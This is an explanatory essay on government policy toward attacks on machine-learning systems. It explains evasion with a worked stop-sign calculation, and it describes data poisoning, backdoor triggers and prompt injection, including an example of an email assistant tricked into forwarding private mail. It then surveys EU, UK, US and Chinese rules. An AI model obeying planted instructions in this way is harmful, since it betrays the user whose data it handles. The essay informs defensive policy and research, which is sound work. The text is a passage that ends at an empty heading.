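# Government policy on attacks against machine learning that are still mostly theoretical

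## The attacks, and what it means to call them theoretical

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To separate junk email from ordinary email, a programmer collects many messages that people have already sorted and runs an algorithm that finds what distinguishes the two groups. Similar software screens card payments for fraud, recognises faces and answers questions in plain language. Some people gain when such software makes mistakes, and adversarial machine learning is the study of how they could cause those mistakes and how to stop them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

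There are far fewer records of attackers doing real damage with these methods, so people often call the threat theoretical. Governments have still written standards and funded research to counter it, and the European Union's AI Act names several of the attacks. Whether that was sensible depends a good deal on what "theoretical" means, because the word covers anything from a proof on paper to a working attack on a commercial product.

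### How a model is made and used

A learning algorithm processes training data and produces a model, which takes a new input and returns an output such as "spam" or "not spam". Developers test the model on data for which they already know the right answers, then release it. An attacker can interfere during training or after release. Developers of large language models, the kind behind chatbots, train them first on huge amounts of text from the internet and then adjust them on smaller, more carefully chosen sets, so more people contribute to the data.

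The model is also only one part of a larger system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) points out that other software usually prepares the model's input and acts on its output, and that some inputs never reach the model. A network intrusion detector, for instance, may send traffic that matches a known attack down a separate path that uses no machine learning. Fooling the model is therefore easier than defeating the whole system.

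Any claim that an attack works depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

### Four attacks

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often slight. In a standard example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and caused a sign classifier to misread them, although a driver would still have read them correctly.

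In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In a 2008 experiment on email filters, researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate messages. A filter trained on this spam learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail.

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. For example, a face-recognition lock with a backdoor could work normally but open for a stranger wearing a particular pair of earrings. Researchers have used earrings and sunglasses as triggers, and the simplest triggers are small patches in the corner of an image. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by supplying a finished model that already contains one. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because the trigger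 rarely turns up by chance.

Prompt injection is specific to language models. Such a model receives the developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides such text in something the model will process for someone else, and the victim is usually the user, who has done nothing unusual. For example, a person asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward private mail to an outside address, and the assistant follows it.

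### A worked example of evasion

The arithmetic of evasion is simple for a linear classifier, the most basic kind of model. Suppose one has to decide whether a 10,000-pixel photograph shows a stop sign. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness, a number between 0 and 1, by a fixed positive or negative weight and adds up the results. A total above zero means "stop sign". The weights have an average absolute value of 0.02, and this photograph scores 1.5.

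An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 times the size of that pixel's weight. The sizes of the weights add up to 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, so the score drops by 0.01 × 200 = 2, from 1.5 to −0.5, and the classifier no longer detects the stop sign. In an ordinary digital image with 256 brightness levels, each pixel has changed by two or three levels.

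*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general rule. If ε is the change to each pixel, m the average absolute weight and n the number of pixels, the score can move by ε × m × n. The shift can be large mainly because an image has so many pixels. With the same weights and only 100 pixels, the attacker could move the score by 0.02.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because the increases and decreases in the score mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.02 and each pixel moves by 0.01 in a random direction, the score typically shifts by about 0.02, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves. This is why a model can work well on blurry or grainy photographs and still fail against someone who chooses the changes. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) scales the same construction to exactly reverse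 any score. In this example, a change of 0.015 per pixel turns 1.5 into −1.5.

It is less clear how far this applies to modern neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. They tested it on handwritten digits, using much larger changes that still left the digits legible. A linear model's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, and one neural network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later cast doubt on the explanation, though not on the attack. It measured how networks respond close to an image and found considerable non-linear behaviour, more of it in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The sum above is therefore exact for linear classifiers but only a rough guide for deeper models.

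It also gives the attacker two large advantages, knowledge of the weights and control over every pixel. Attackers without the weights can query the model, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They can also work out the changes on a model of their own and hope that they carry over. Attacking a real road sign with stickers is harder because the changes have to work at different distances and angles and in different light.

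### Five levels of evidence

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In September 2025, MITRE began grading each technique in the catalogue by the evidence behind it (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" techniques have worked in research settings, "demonstrated" ones in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" ones in a real attack. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these grades.

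For policy, the scale needs another step at each end. One is for attacks that exist only as mathematics, and the other is for attacks that have hurt someone, since an attack can be used without doing harm. The examples in the table all come from Vassilev and colleagues.

| Level | What the evidence consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved possible | A mathematical argument that the attack exists under stated assumptions | Backdoors that are undetectable in theory |
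| Shown in a laboratory | An experiment on the researchers' own model, usually with standard test data | The first image backdoor, from 2017, with a small patch as its trigger |
| Shown by researchers on a product in use | A proof of concept against a commercial or public system, without a real victim | Evasion of Proofpoint's email protection, with the help of a copycat model |
| Used by real attackers | A record of someone with a motive trying it in the wild | Millions of emails sent to poison Gmail's spam filter |
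| Measured harm | A loss that someone has counted and traced to the attack | Few clear cases; the nearest is a fraud that involved face recognition |

The fraud in the last row shows why cases at the top of the scale need careful interpretation. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past the identity service ID.me, as part of a scheme to claim $2.5 million in unemployment benefits. This is evasion, because he changed the input and the system misjudged it, but it has little in common with making ten thousand calculated changes to pixels. The $2.5 million also covers the whole scheme, so it is only an upper limit on the losses from the evasion itself.

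Attackers have used crude methods elsewhere too. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Real attackers therefore use crude evasion, while the evidence for calculated evasion comes mainly from researchers' own work. It is wrong to cite the wigs as proof that calculated attacks are a present danger, or to call evasion as a whole hypothetical.

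Data poisoning also includes both attacks that have happened and attacks that are still theoretical. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list are the mailings to Gmail, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and a set of doctored ransomware samples submitted to the malware-checking service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. None of the cases involved a backdoor, and none is evidence that anyone has poisoned the web text on which developers train large language models, though researchers have pointed out that an attacker could buy lapsed web addresses that training sets still link to. The same taxonomy, from March 2025, describes indirect prompt injection mainly through researchers' proofs of concept.

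Whether an attack is "theoretical" should be judged attack by attack, and each judgement should be dated. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly to deliver updates faster, according to Cunningham and Dotter. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found that 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, meaning standard test sets. An attack can be studied extensively in the laboratory without getting any closer to use.

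### Vulnerability, incidence and risk

Much of the disagreement over these attacks comes from confusing vulnerability, incidence and risk. Vulnerability means that an attack can be done. Incidence is how often attackers do it, among a stated number of systems, pages or organisations over a stated time. Risk is the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its harm, which *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) expresses as a cost. The stop-sign calculation establishes vulnerability, but not incidence or risk.

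Measuring how common attacks are requires a denominator. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. That would be about 8% of checks if the service had carried out one million, but fewer than one in a thousand if it had carried out 100 million. The phishing study does have a denominator, but it covers only pages that the detector found doubtful. The study's 100 pages are about 2% of those 4,600, a share that can't be applied to all phishing pages or to pages that the detector confidently passed as safe.

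Whether a defence is worthwhile depends partly on what share of inputs are attacks, as a calculation by Raff and colleagues shows. Developers can train a model to resist adversarial examples, but the resulting robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose the normal model is right on 95% of ordinary inputs, 1% of all inputs are attacks, and every attack on it succeeds. Suppose also that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors are equally harmful. The robust model is then worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, even before counting the extra cost of training it. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the owner should accept a loss of accuracy of at most about a hundredth of a percentage point.

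Greater harm can offset the rarity of attacks. By the same equation, if attacks are a hundred times rarer but each successful one does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, the owner should accept almost the same loss of accuracy as before. Neither low incidence alone nor a dramatic demonstration is enough to judge the size of a risk.

Governments find it hard to set policy on attacks that researchers have shown in a laboratory, or on a product in use, when there is little or no record of real attackers using them. The vulnerability is not in doubt, but the incidence is unknown or close to zero, and the harm is a guess. An attack with measured harm is a more familiar kind of problem, and if an attack exists only as a proof, a government can do little beyond funding research.

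In *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers from the US think tank R Street, Fatima grants that researchers often explore these attacks in controlled settings but adds that the weaknesses could become real threats. Fatima recommends building security in from the start while avoiding excessive precaution, which is reasonable but leaves open how much precaution is excessive. Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build robust models at all, but their calculation covers only a company's own losses. A government also has to count losses to people outside the company, such as patients or other drivers, and this could change the answer for some systems.

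## What governments have required and recommended

Governments have mostly published advice on these attacks. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires some systems to be protected against data poisoning and adversarial examples, with fines for noncompliance. In 2026 the EU postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest. The United Kingdom has a voluntary code. The United States has published guidance and has also issued orders to its defence department. China has binding rules on training data and has issued official warnings about poisoning.

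### The AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or remote biometric identification, or if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The protection must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", which the article does not define. Prompt injection is not listed, although it arguably counts as an adversarial example.

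Makers must take measures against the listed attacks only "where appropriate", and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. A hospital supplier that trains a model only on records from a closed network could accept that its system must resist attack and still argue that it needs no special defence against poisoning. This flexibility is sensible, since many systems would not benefit from the same defence. But it makes the duty depend on how likely an attack is, which nobody has measured for most of these attacks.

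The law firm Lewis Silkin says the Act does little to explain the attacks or indicate what response would be appropriate, and refers readers to the US taxonomy from NIST. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers the largest general-purpose models.

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than a certain amount of computation. Developers of these models must provide adequate cyber security for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, this duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The duty doesn't refer to any specific attack, but the Act's preamble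 mentions leaks, unauthorised access and theft in this connection. It is therefore mostly about keeping intruders away from the model, and much less about stopping someone from planting text on a website that the developer will later collect. A separate part of Article 55 requires these developers to test their models by attacking them.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive purposes and a year later for AI in regulated products. Less than a month before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 15(5). Nothing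 in its preamble suggests that legislators had come to doubt that the attacks were a risk, and it lists vulnerability to attack by third parties among the risks specific to AI.

The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules take effect six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards, while the trade association CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates. Consumer and civil society groups objected to the delay. The final law has fixed dates, so the duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission estimated that later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but that estimate covers all the high-risk rules and doesn't give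 a separate figure for Article 15(5).

A maker that has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without any of the protections in Article 15(5). Makers that often redesign their software will lose this exemption quickly, but others have a reason to leave an old design unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

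The amending regulation also allows exceptions by sector. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may then limit how particular requirements apply, including those in Article 15. AI in machinery moves out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

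The amendment also copied a provision from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for hardware and software, into the AI Act to make it easier to find. Under this provision, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the security requirements of Article 15 too. The preamble limits this to requirements covered by the maker's formal declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act, so ordinary measures such as software updates may not be enough to satisfy the rule on adversarial examples. Whether the provision weakens protection will depend on how closely the people who check those declarations look for attacks on the model itself.

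### The missing standard

Because a legal requirement for "appropriate" measures lacks detail, the EU supplements it with harmonised standards, which are technical documents that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the cyber security standard was still a draft.

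To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a delayed standard could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

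The draft security standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for consultation in May 2026 and is much more specific than the Act. It has separate clauses for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, covering how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each problem. Another clause covers threats to generative models. The draft also requires makers to test their systems, including for resistance to poisoning and against adversarial attacks run under stated assumptions about what the attacker knows.

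According to the draft, nobody can eliminate all these risks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a maker may substitute another measure if it justifies the choice in writing. The draft's definition of risk again combines harm with probability, and a maker has to identify the threats, judge which risks are relevant and decide which ones to accept. Because there are almost no recorded cases of calculated evasion or of backdoors in real use, one company could reasonably put the probability close to zero while a competitor with a similar product assumed the worst. The standard will require both to write down their reasoning, which is useful to an inspector, but it cannot provide the probability.

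The German standards body DIN (2026) took comments until 15 July 2026, and a standards catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard creates the presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. If CEN and CENELEC keep to the January date, makers of recruitment or credit-scoring systems will have less than eleven months between seeing the final text and having to comply, and the review will take up part of that time.

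### The British code and the European standard based on it

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems, from design to disposal. Under each principle, it marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". The code is voluntary, so a company can ignore a requirement without breaking the law. The code covers developers, the organisations that run AI systems and those that control the data, but exempts academics who build systems only for research.

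Most of the code is familiar security practice applied to AI: keep an inventory, control access, train staff, plan for incidents and install updates. It names particular attacks only in the text under its 13 headings. Under the code, developers and operators shall design systems to withstand adversarial attacks. Their threat analysis should cover data poisoning, as well as model inversion and membership inference, which are ways to recover private information about training data from a trained model. Developers who offer outside access to a model shall limit attacks through that access, for instance by capping how fast a customer can send queries. Such a cap also hinders black-box evasion.

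Under the code's most distinctive provision, developers must record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include the web address of each page and the date of collection. The government requires this because it accepts that a developer will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". A developer who later hears that a site was poisoned can use the record to check whether the bad pages went into the model, although the record does not prevent poisoning. Keeping the record costs little compared with retraining a large model, so it is a reasonable precaution even if such attacks turn out to be very rare.

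The code also allows operators to consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. The government acknowledges that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place.

From the start, the government meant to turn the code into an international standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies and governments from outside Europe. ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The standard keeps the 13 principles, and buyers around the world can cite it in contracts. It remains voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the standards that do.

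### American guidance and the defence act

In March 2025, NIST published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks. The taxonomy gives agencies, companies and researchers common names for the attacks and describes the known defences and their weaknesses, but it imposes no requirements. Its influence comes from others using it. For example, a London law firm recommends it to readers trying to understand a European statute.

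More practical advice followed in May 2025, when the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance treats poisoning as a problem of the data supply chain. It warns about lapsed web addresses and about attackers who edit a public page shortly before someone copies it for training. It mainly recommends tracking where data came from and using digital signatures and cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the people who compile a dataset publish the hashes, users can tell whether a page has changed since it was first collected, but not whether it was already poisoned at that point.

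Congress went further in December 2025, but only for defence. Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to put in place a security policy for the department's AI. The policy must cover prompt injection, model tampering, data leakage, the copying of models through their outputs, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules), supply chain attacks and model serialization attacks (ordinary malware hidden in the file that stores a model). The section does not name data poisoning or adversarial examples, but its list is open-ended and it also calls for standards to protect systems against corruption and manipulation.

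*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it through procurement rules. It lists data poisoning, along with counterfeit parts, as a supply chain risk. The framework must build on existing security rules as far as possible and reserve its strictest requirements for the most capable systems. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development, which is an unusually direct instruction for a security law.

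The policy under section 1512 and an update to Congress on section 1513 were due on 16 June 2026, and a report on the department's AI security practices was due on 31 August. Both dates have passed. The law requires the department to send the report and the update to congressional committees but not to publish them or the policy, so the public may not learn how far the department has complied. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the new procurement rules, and it places no obligation on contractors until those rules exist.

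### Medical devices

Medical devices are a good test of how seriously a regulator takes these attacks, because a successful one could injure someone who had no say in how the maker built the device. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It lists data poisoning, evasion and model theft among the threats these devices may face, and it recommends that makers explain in their applications how they address such risks. Like all FDA guidance, it is not binding.

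The law is more specific about ordinary cyber security. Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks them. The statute is broad enough for a reviewer to ask about poisoning as well, but it does not specifically require a document on that subject.

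### China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, binding since August 2023, require providers to use lawful sources of training data and to improve the data's quality, but do not mention poisoning. In February 2024, the country's cyber security standards committee issued a technical document stating that developers should sample each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The document later became the basis of a recommended national standard, in effect since November 2025.

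The official warnings describe a much smaller and better hidden threat. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security told the public that a training set with only 0.01% false text could increase a model's harmful output by 11.2%. That share is one five-hundredth of the 5% at which the standards committee tells developers to reject a source. The two figures measure different things, since the 5% limit applies to each source and to content that the state prohibits, while the ministry was talking about falsehoods in the whole training set. Even so, the comparison shows that the limit was not designed with poisoning in mind, and a developer could follow it exactly and still take in a small amount of planted text.

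China's national framework for AI safety, issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, names both poisoning and adversarial attacks, but it is only guidance. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a general article on AI that supports research and calls for better risk monitoring, but it does not single out these attacks.

| Instrument | Date | Status | Attacks named | What it asks for | When it applies |
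|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | 2024 | Binding, with fines | Data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks | Measures against them "where appropriate" | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | 2024 | Binding, with fines | None | Adequate security for the largest general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |
| UK Code of Practice | January 2025 | Voluntary | Data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, model inversion, membership inference | Threat analysis, testing, records of public training data | Since publication |
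| ETSI EN 304 223 | January 2026 | Voluntary | Broadly those in the UK code | The UK code's 13 principles, as a standard | Since publication |
| NIST taxonomy | March 2025 | Reference work | Evasion, poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection, privacy attacks | Nothing | Not applicable |
| *AI Data Security* | May 2025 | Advice | Data poisoning | Tracking of sources, signatures and hashes | Since publication |
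| US defence act, section 1512 | December 2025 | Binding on the Defense Department | Prompt injection, tampering, jailbreaks, model copying and others | A security policy and a report to Congress | Policy due 16 June 2026, report 31 August 2026 |
| US defence act, section 1513 | December 2025 | Binding on the department, later on contractors | Data poisoning, tampering | A security framework for suppliers | No deadline for the framework |
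| FDA draft guidance | January 2025 | Non-binding | Data poisoning, evasion, model theft | An account of these risks in applications | No fixed date |
| China's Interim Measures | 2023 | Binding | None | Lawful and better training data | Since 15 August 2023 |
| Chinese state security warning | August 2025 | Advice | Data poisoning | Public vigilance | Not applicable |

### Whether this amounts to priority

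Most of these documents name at least one of the attacks, but this is weak evidence that governments treat them as urgent, because adding a phrase to a list takes a drafter almost no effort. Deadlines, funding and penalties for those who do too little are better signs of priority.

By that standard, governments have done little. Article 15(5) has a deadline and carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. It is the only measure here under which private companies can be fined for neglecting a named attack, and it will not apply for another year. Section 1512 set short deadlines but no penalty, and it binds only the department. None of the measures comes with a budget. Section 1513 comes closest, since it requires the department to work out what resources its framework will need. Governments have paid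 for research on these attacks, but through separate programmes.

Requirements for ordinary cyber security are more binding than those for AI. In Britain, a company that sells a consumer device with an easily guessed default password can face a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, but it can disregard the AI code without legal consequence. US defence contractors must already meet security standards for ordinary data to win certain contracts, while section 1513 only instructs the department to extend that system to AI. Similarly, a statute covers the security of connected medical devices, but the FDA's advice on the AI inside them is still a draft.

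The EU is a partial exception because its law requires both kinds of security. The Cyber Resilience Act becomes fully applicable on 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk AI duties. Its standards are late too. ETSI put 17 of them forward for approval only in August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*), and the first was published on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). The slow progress on AI security therefore partly reflects the usual pace of European standard-setting. However, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that connect to a device or network, whereas Article 15(5) will apply only to new or substantially redesigned high-risk systems. Makers of products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers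 are actively exploiting since September 2026.

Governments have recognised these attacks but have not made them a priority. The EU did write adversarial examples into a statute when the evidence for them came almost entirely from researchers. But in most places the binding rules cover ordinary security, and measures specific to AI are optional.

This arrangement works reasonably well against some of the attacks. An intruder who cannot get into a company's data store cannot poison the data there, and a supplier's signature makes it harder to swap a model for one with a backdoor. But access controls do nothing against a sticker on a road sign, a poisoned public web page or an email with hidden instructions, because the attacker uses a channel that the system has to leave open. The current documents also give the least guidance on these attacks, beyond a general demand for resilience.

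## Why governments acted before attacks were common

Officials seldom claimed that attacks were common when they wrote these rules. Most argued that AI was spreading quickly and that its makers should build security in from the start. The main exception was an American commission, which told Congress in 2021 that attacks were already happening, relying largely on work by Microsoft researchers.

### What British officials said

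In May 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its proposal, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, together with the research behind it. The proposal gives several reasons for acting. Millions of people and organisations were already using AI every day, and officials expected that rapid adoption without security would leave widespread weaknesses, affecting users' data and possibly national security. Many businesses also did not know what protection to expect from developers. A common baseline would give buyers a standard to ask for and let careful developers advertise their security.

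None of these reasons depends on how often attacks happen, and neither does a related American argument. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, from the think tank America First Policy Institute, argues that federal agencies are slow to deploy AI agents partly because they worry about poisoning and hijacking, and that better security would speed adoption. If so, fear of an attack can delay adoption even when the attack is very rare.

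DSIT also already had a policy it could apply, "secure by design", which makes manufacturers responsible for building security into their products because officials do not think consumers should have to do that work. Britain applied the policy to internet-connected consumer devices in a voluntary code in 2018, and later turned part of that code into law. It then issued a code for app stores before moving on to AI.

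The comparison with consumer devices is weak in one respect, because AI had no similar record of attacks when officials borrowed the remedy. By 2018, criminals had already taken over huge numbers of cameras and routers by trying default passwords, most notoriously in the Mirai attacks of 2016.

### What the British evidence contained

DSIT commissioned a risk assessment, two reviews of published work and a survey of businesses. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University wrote the risk assessment, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024). It is the most useful of the four here because they looked for actual attacks. Its summary mentions 23 case studies, but its table lists 22. Researchers or security testers carried out the attacks in 17 of these, some of them on their own employer's products, and real attackers were involved in only five.

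| Case | What the attackers did | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Sent it abusive messages until it produced similar ones | Data poisoning |
| Shanghai tax office, 2018–2020 | Hijacked the camera in a face-recognition check to impersonate other people | Evasion |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Submitted altered ransomware samples | Data poisoning |
| ID.me in California, 2020–2021 | Wore wigs to match selfies to fake driver's licences | Evasion |
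| PyTorch, December 2022 | Uploaded malware under the name of a component that this machine learning software uses | Ordinary software attack |

The assessment gives a financial loss only for the two face-recognition frauds: at least $3.4 million in California and $77 million in Shanghai. As in the New Jersey case, each sum covers the whole fraud. None of the five cases involved a backdoor or calculated evasion. The PyTorch attackers stole data from the computers of people who installed the software, and did not target a model.

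The assessors acknowledged that the scarcity of real cases limited their conclusions. They invited 17 organisations to interviews, but only seven took part, and just one of those had deployed its own AI system. They declined to rank the vulnerabilities they found, partly because they knew of no research on which to base a ranking. The assessment therefore lists what could go wrong without estimating how likely any of it is.

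It describes 32 vulnerabilities and labels only 11 as specific to AI. The other 21 are wholly or partly ordinary software problems, such as weak passwords and late security updates. This helps explain why so much of the British code consists of familiar security practice.

DSIT acknowledged that only "a few" of the incidents were real, but still concluded that the government had reason to intervene. It chose to give advice rather than consult on binding rules, partly because it wanted to understand the evidence more fully first.

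The two reviews covered research and recommendations and did not count attacks. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* analysed 415 sources in full, and according to DSIT only 28% of them came from industry, where most evidence of real attacks would be. A later review for the government covered more than 9,100 sources published since 2020. It still named data integrity as one of five areas that need more research, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*.

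### The 2024 consultation

DSIT consulted the public from May to August 2024 and received 123 responses. The main question was whether respondents agreed with the plan for a voluntary code that would then form the basis of a global standard. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that, of the 116 people and organisations that answered this question, 80% agreed, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know.

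The 11% who objected amount to about 13 respondents. Some thought no new standard was needed, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. The published figures don't show how many took each view. Only 32 respondents, including supporters of the plan, gave reasons. The government cited the scale of support when it explained why it would not make the code binding.

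The plan was popular with those who chose to reply to the consultation, including trade associations and security professionals. The consultation added little to the evidence on attacks, because DSIT did not ask respondents whether they had experienced any. Respondents were less sure that the code would work. Only 45% of those who answered thought it was detailed enough to help improve security, and DSIT commissioned a guide to putting it into practice.

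The government's language was sometimes stronger than its evidence. In the foreword to the response, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, referred to "very real security threats", but DSIT's research contained little evidence that criminals were exploiting the weaknesses.

### The American claim that attacks were happening

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to study what AI meant for defence. The commission published its final report in March 2021. *Defending America in the AI Era*, its summary of the chapter on threats, says that the "threat is not hypothetical" and that attacks on AI were already affecting commercial systems.

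The commission's only source for this claim was a blog post from October 2020 by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Ann Johnson of Microsoft. For examples of attacks, it cited a list of cases from a joint project of Microsoft and MITRE, the forerunner of MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. To show that companies were unprepared, it cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to protect their systems. Siva Kumar was also the survey's lead author.

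The claim had a factual basis, since Internet users had corrupted Tay five years earlier and the Shanghai fraud had already taken place. But the commission described attacks that "commercial firms and researchers have documented" without separating demonstrations from crimes or counting real victims. In 2020, Microsoft or MITRE carried out several of the tests in the British table, so the two governments probably relied on some of the same cases.

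*AI Security*, an extract from Siva Kumar and Anderson's 2023 book, quotes the commission's sentence to show that the danger is real. Someone who read the blog post, the commission's report and the book could easily count three independent sources, but the blog post supplied much of the report's evidence and shares an author with the book.

According to Siva Kumar and Anderson, the report still persuaded Congress to provide more money for experts such as Jane Pinelis, who tested AI for the Defense Department and had been trying to convince the Pentagon to take these weaknesses more seriously.

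### The European case

The European Commission described the risk as a possibility. The executive summary of its 2021 *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* states in general terms that some AI systems "may create new risks" to safety and security, and may make existing risks more likely or more severe. The preamble to the final EU AI Act likewise explains the security requirements by describing how attackers can exploit training data or trained models, without mentioning an actual attack.

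Legislating before attacks are common is normal for a law like the AI Act, which follows the model of EU product safety rules. Those rules require makers to deal with foreseeable hazards before they sell a product. A lift manufacturer has to guard against a broken cable even if none of its cables has ever broken. For an AI system, a laboratory demonstration of an attack may be enough to show that the hazard is foreseeable.

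### Rules copied from one body to the next

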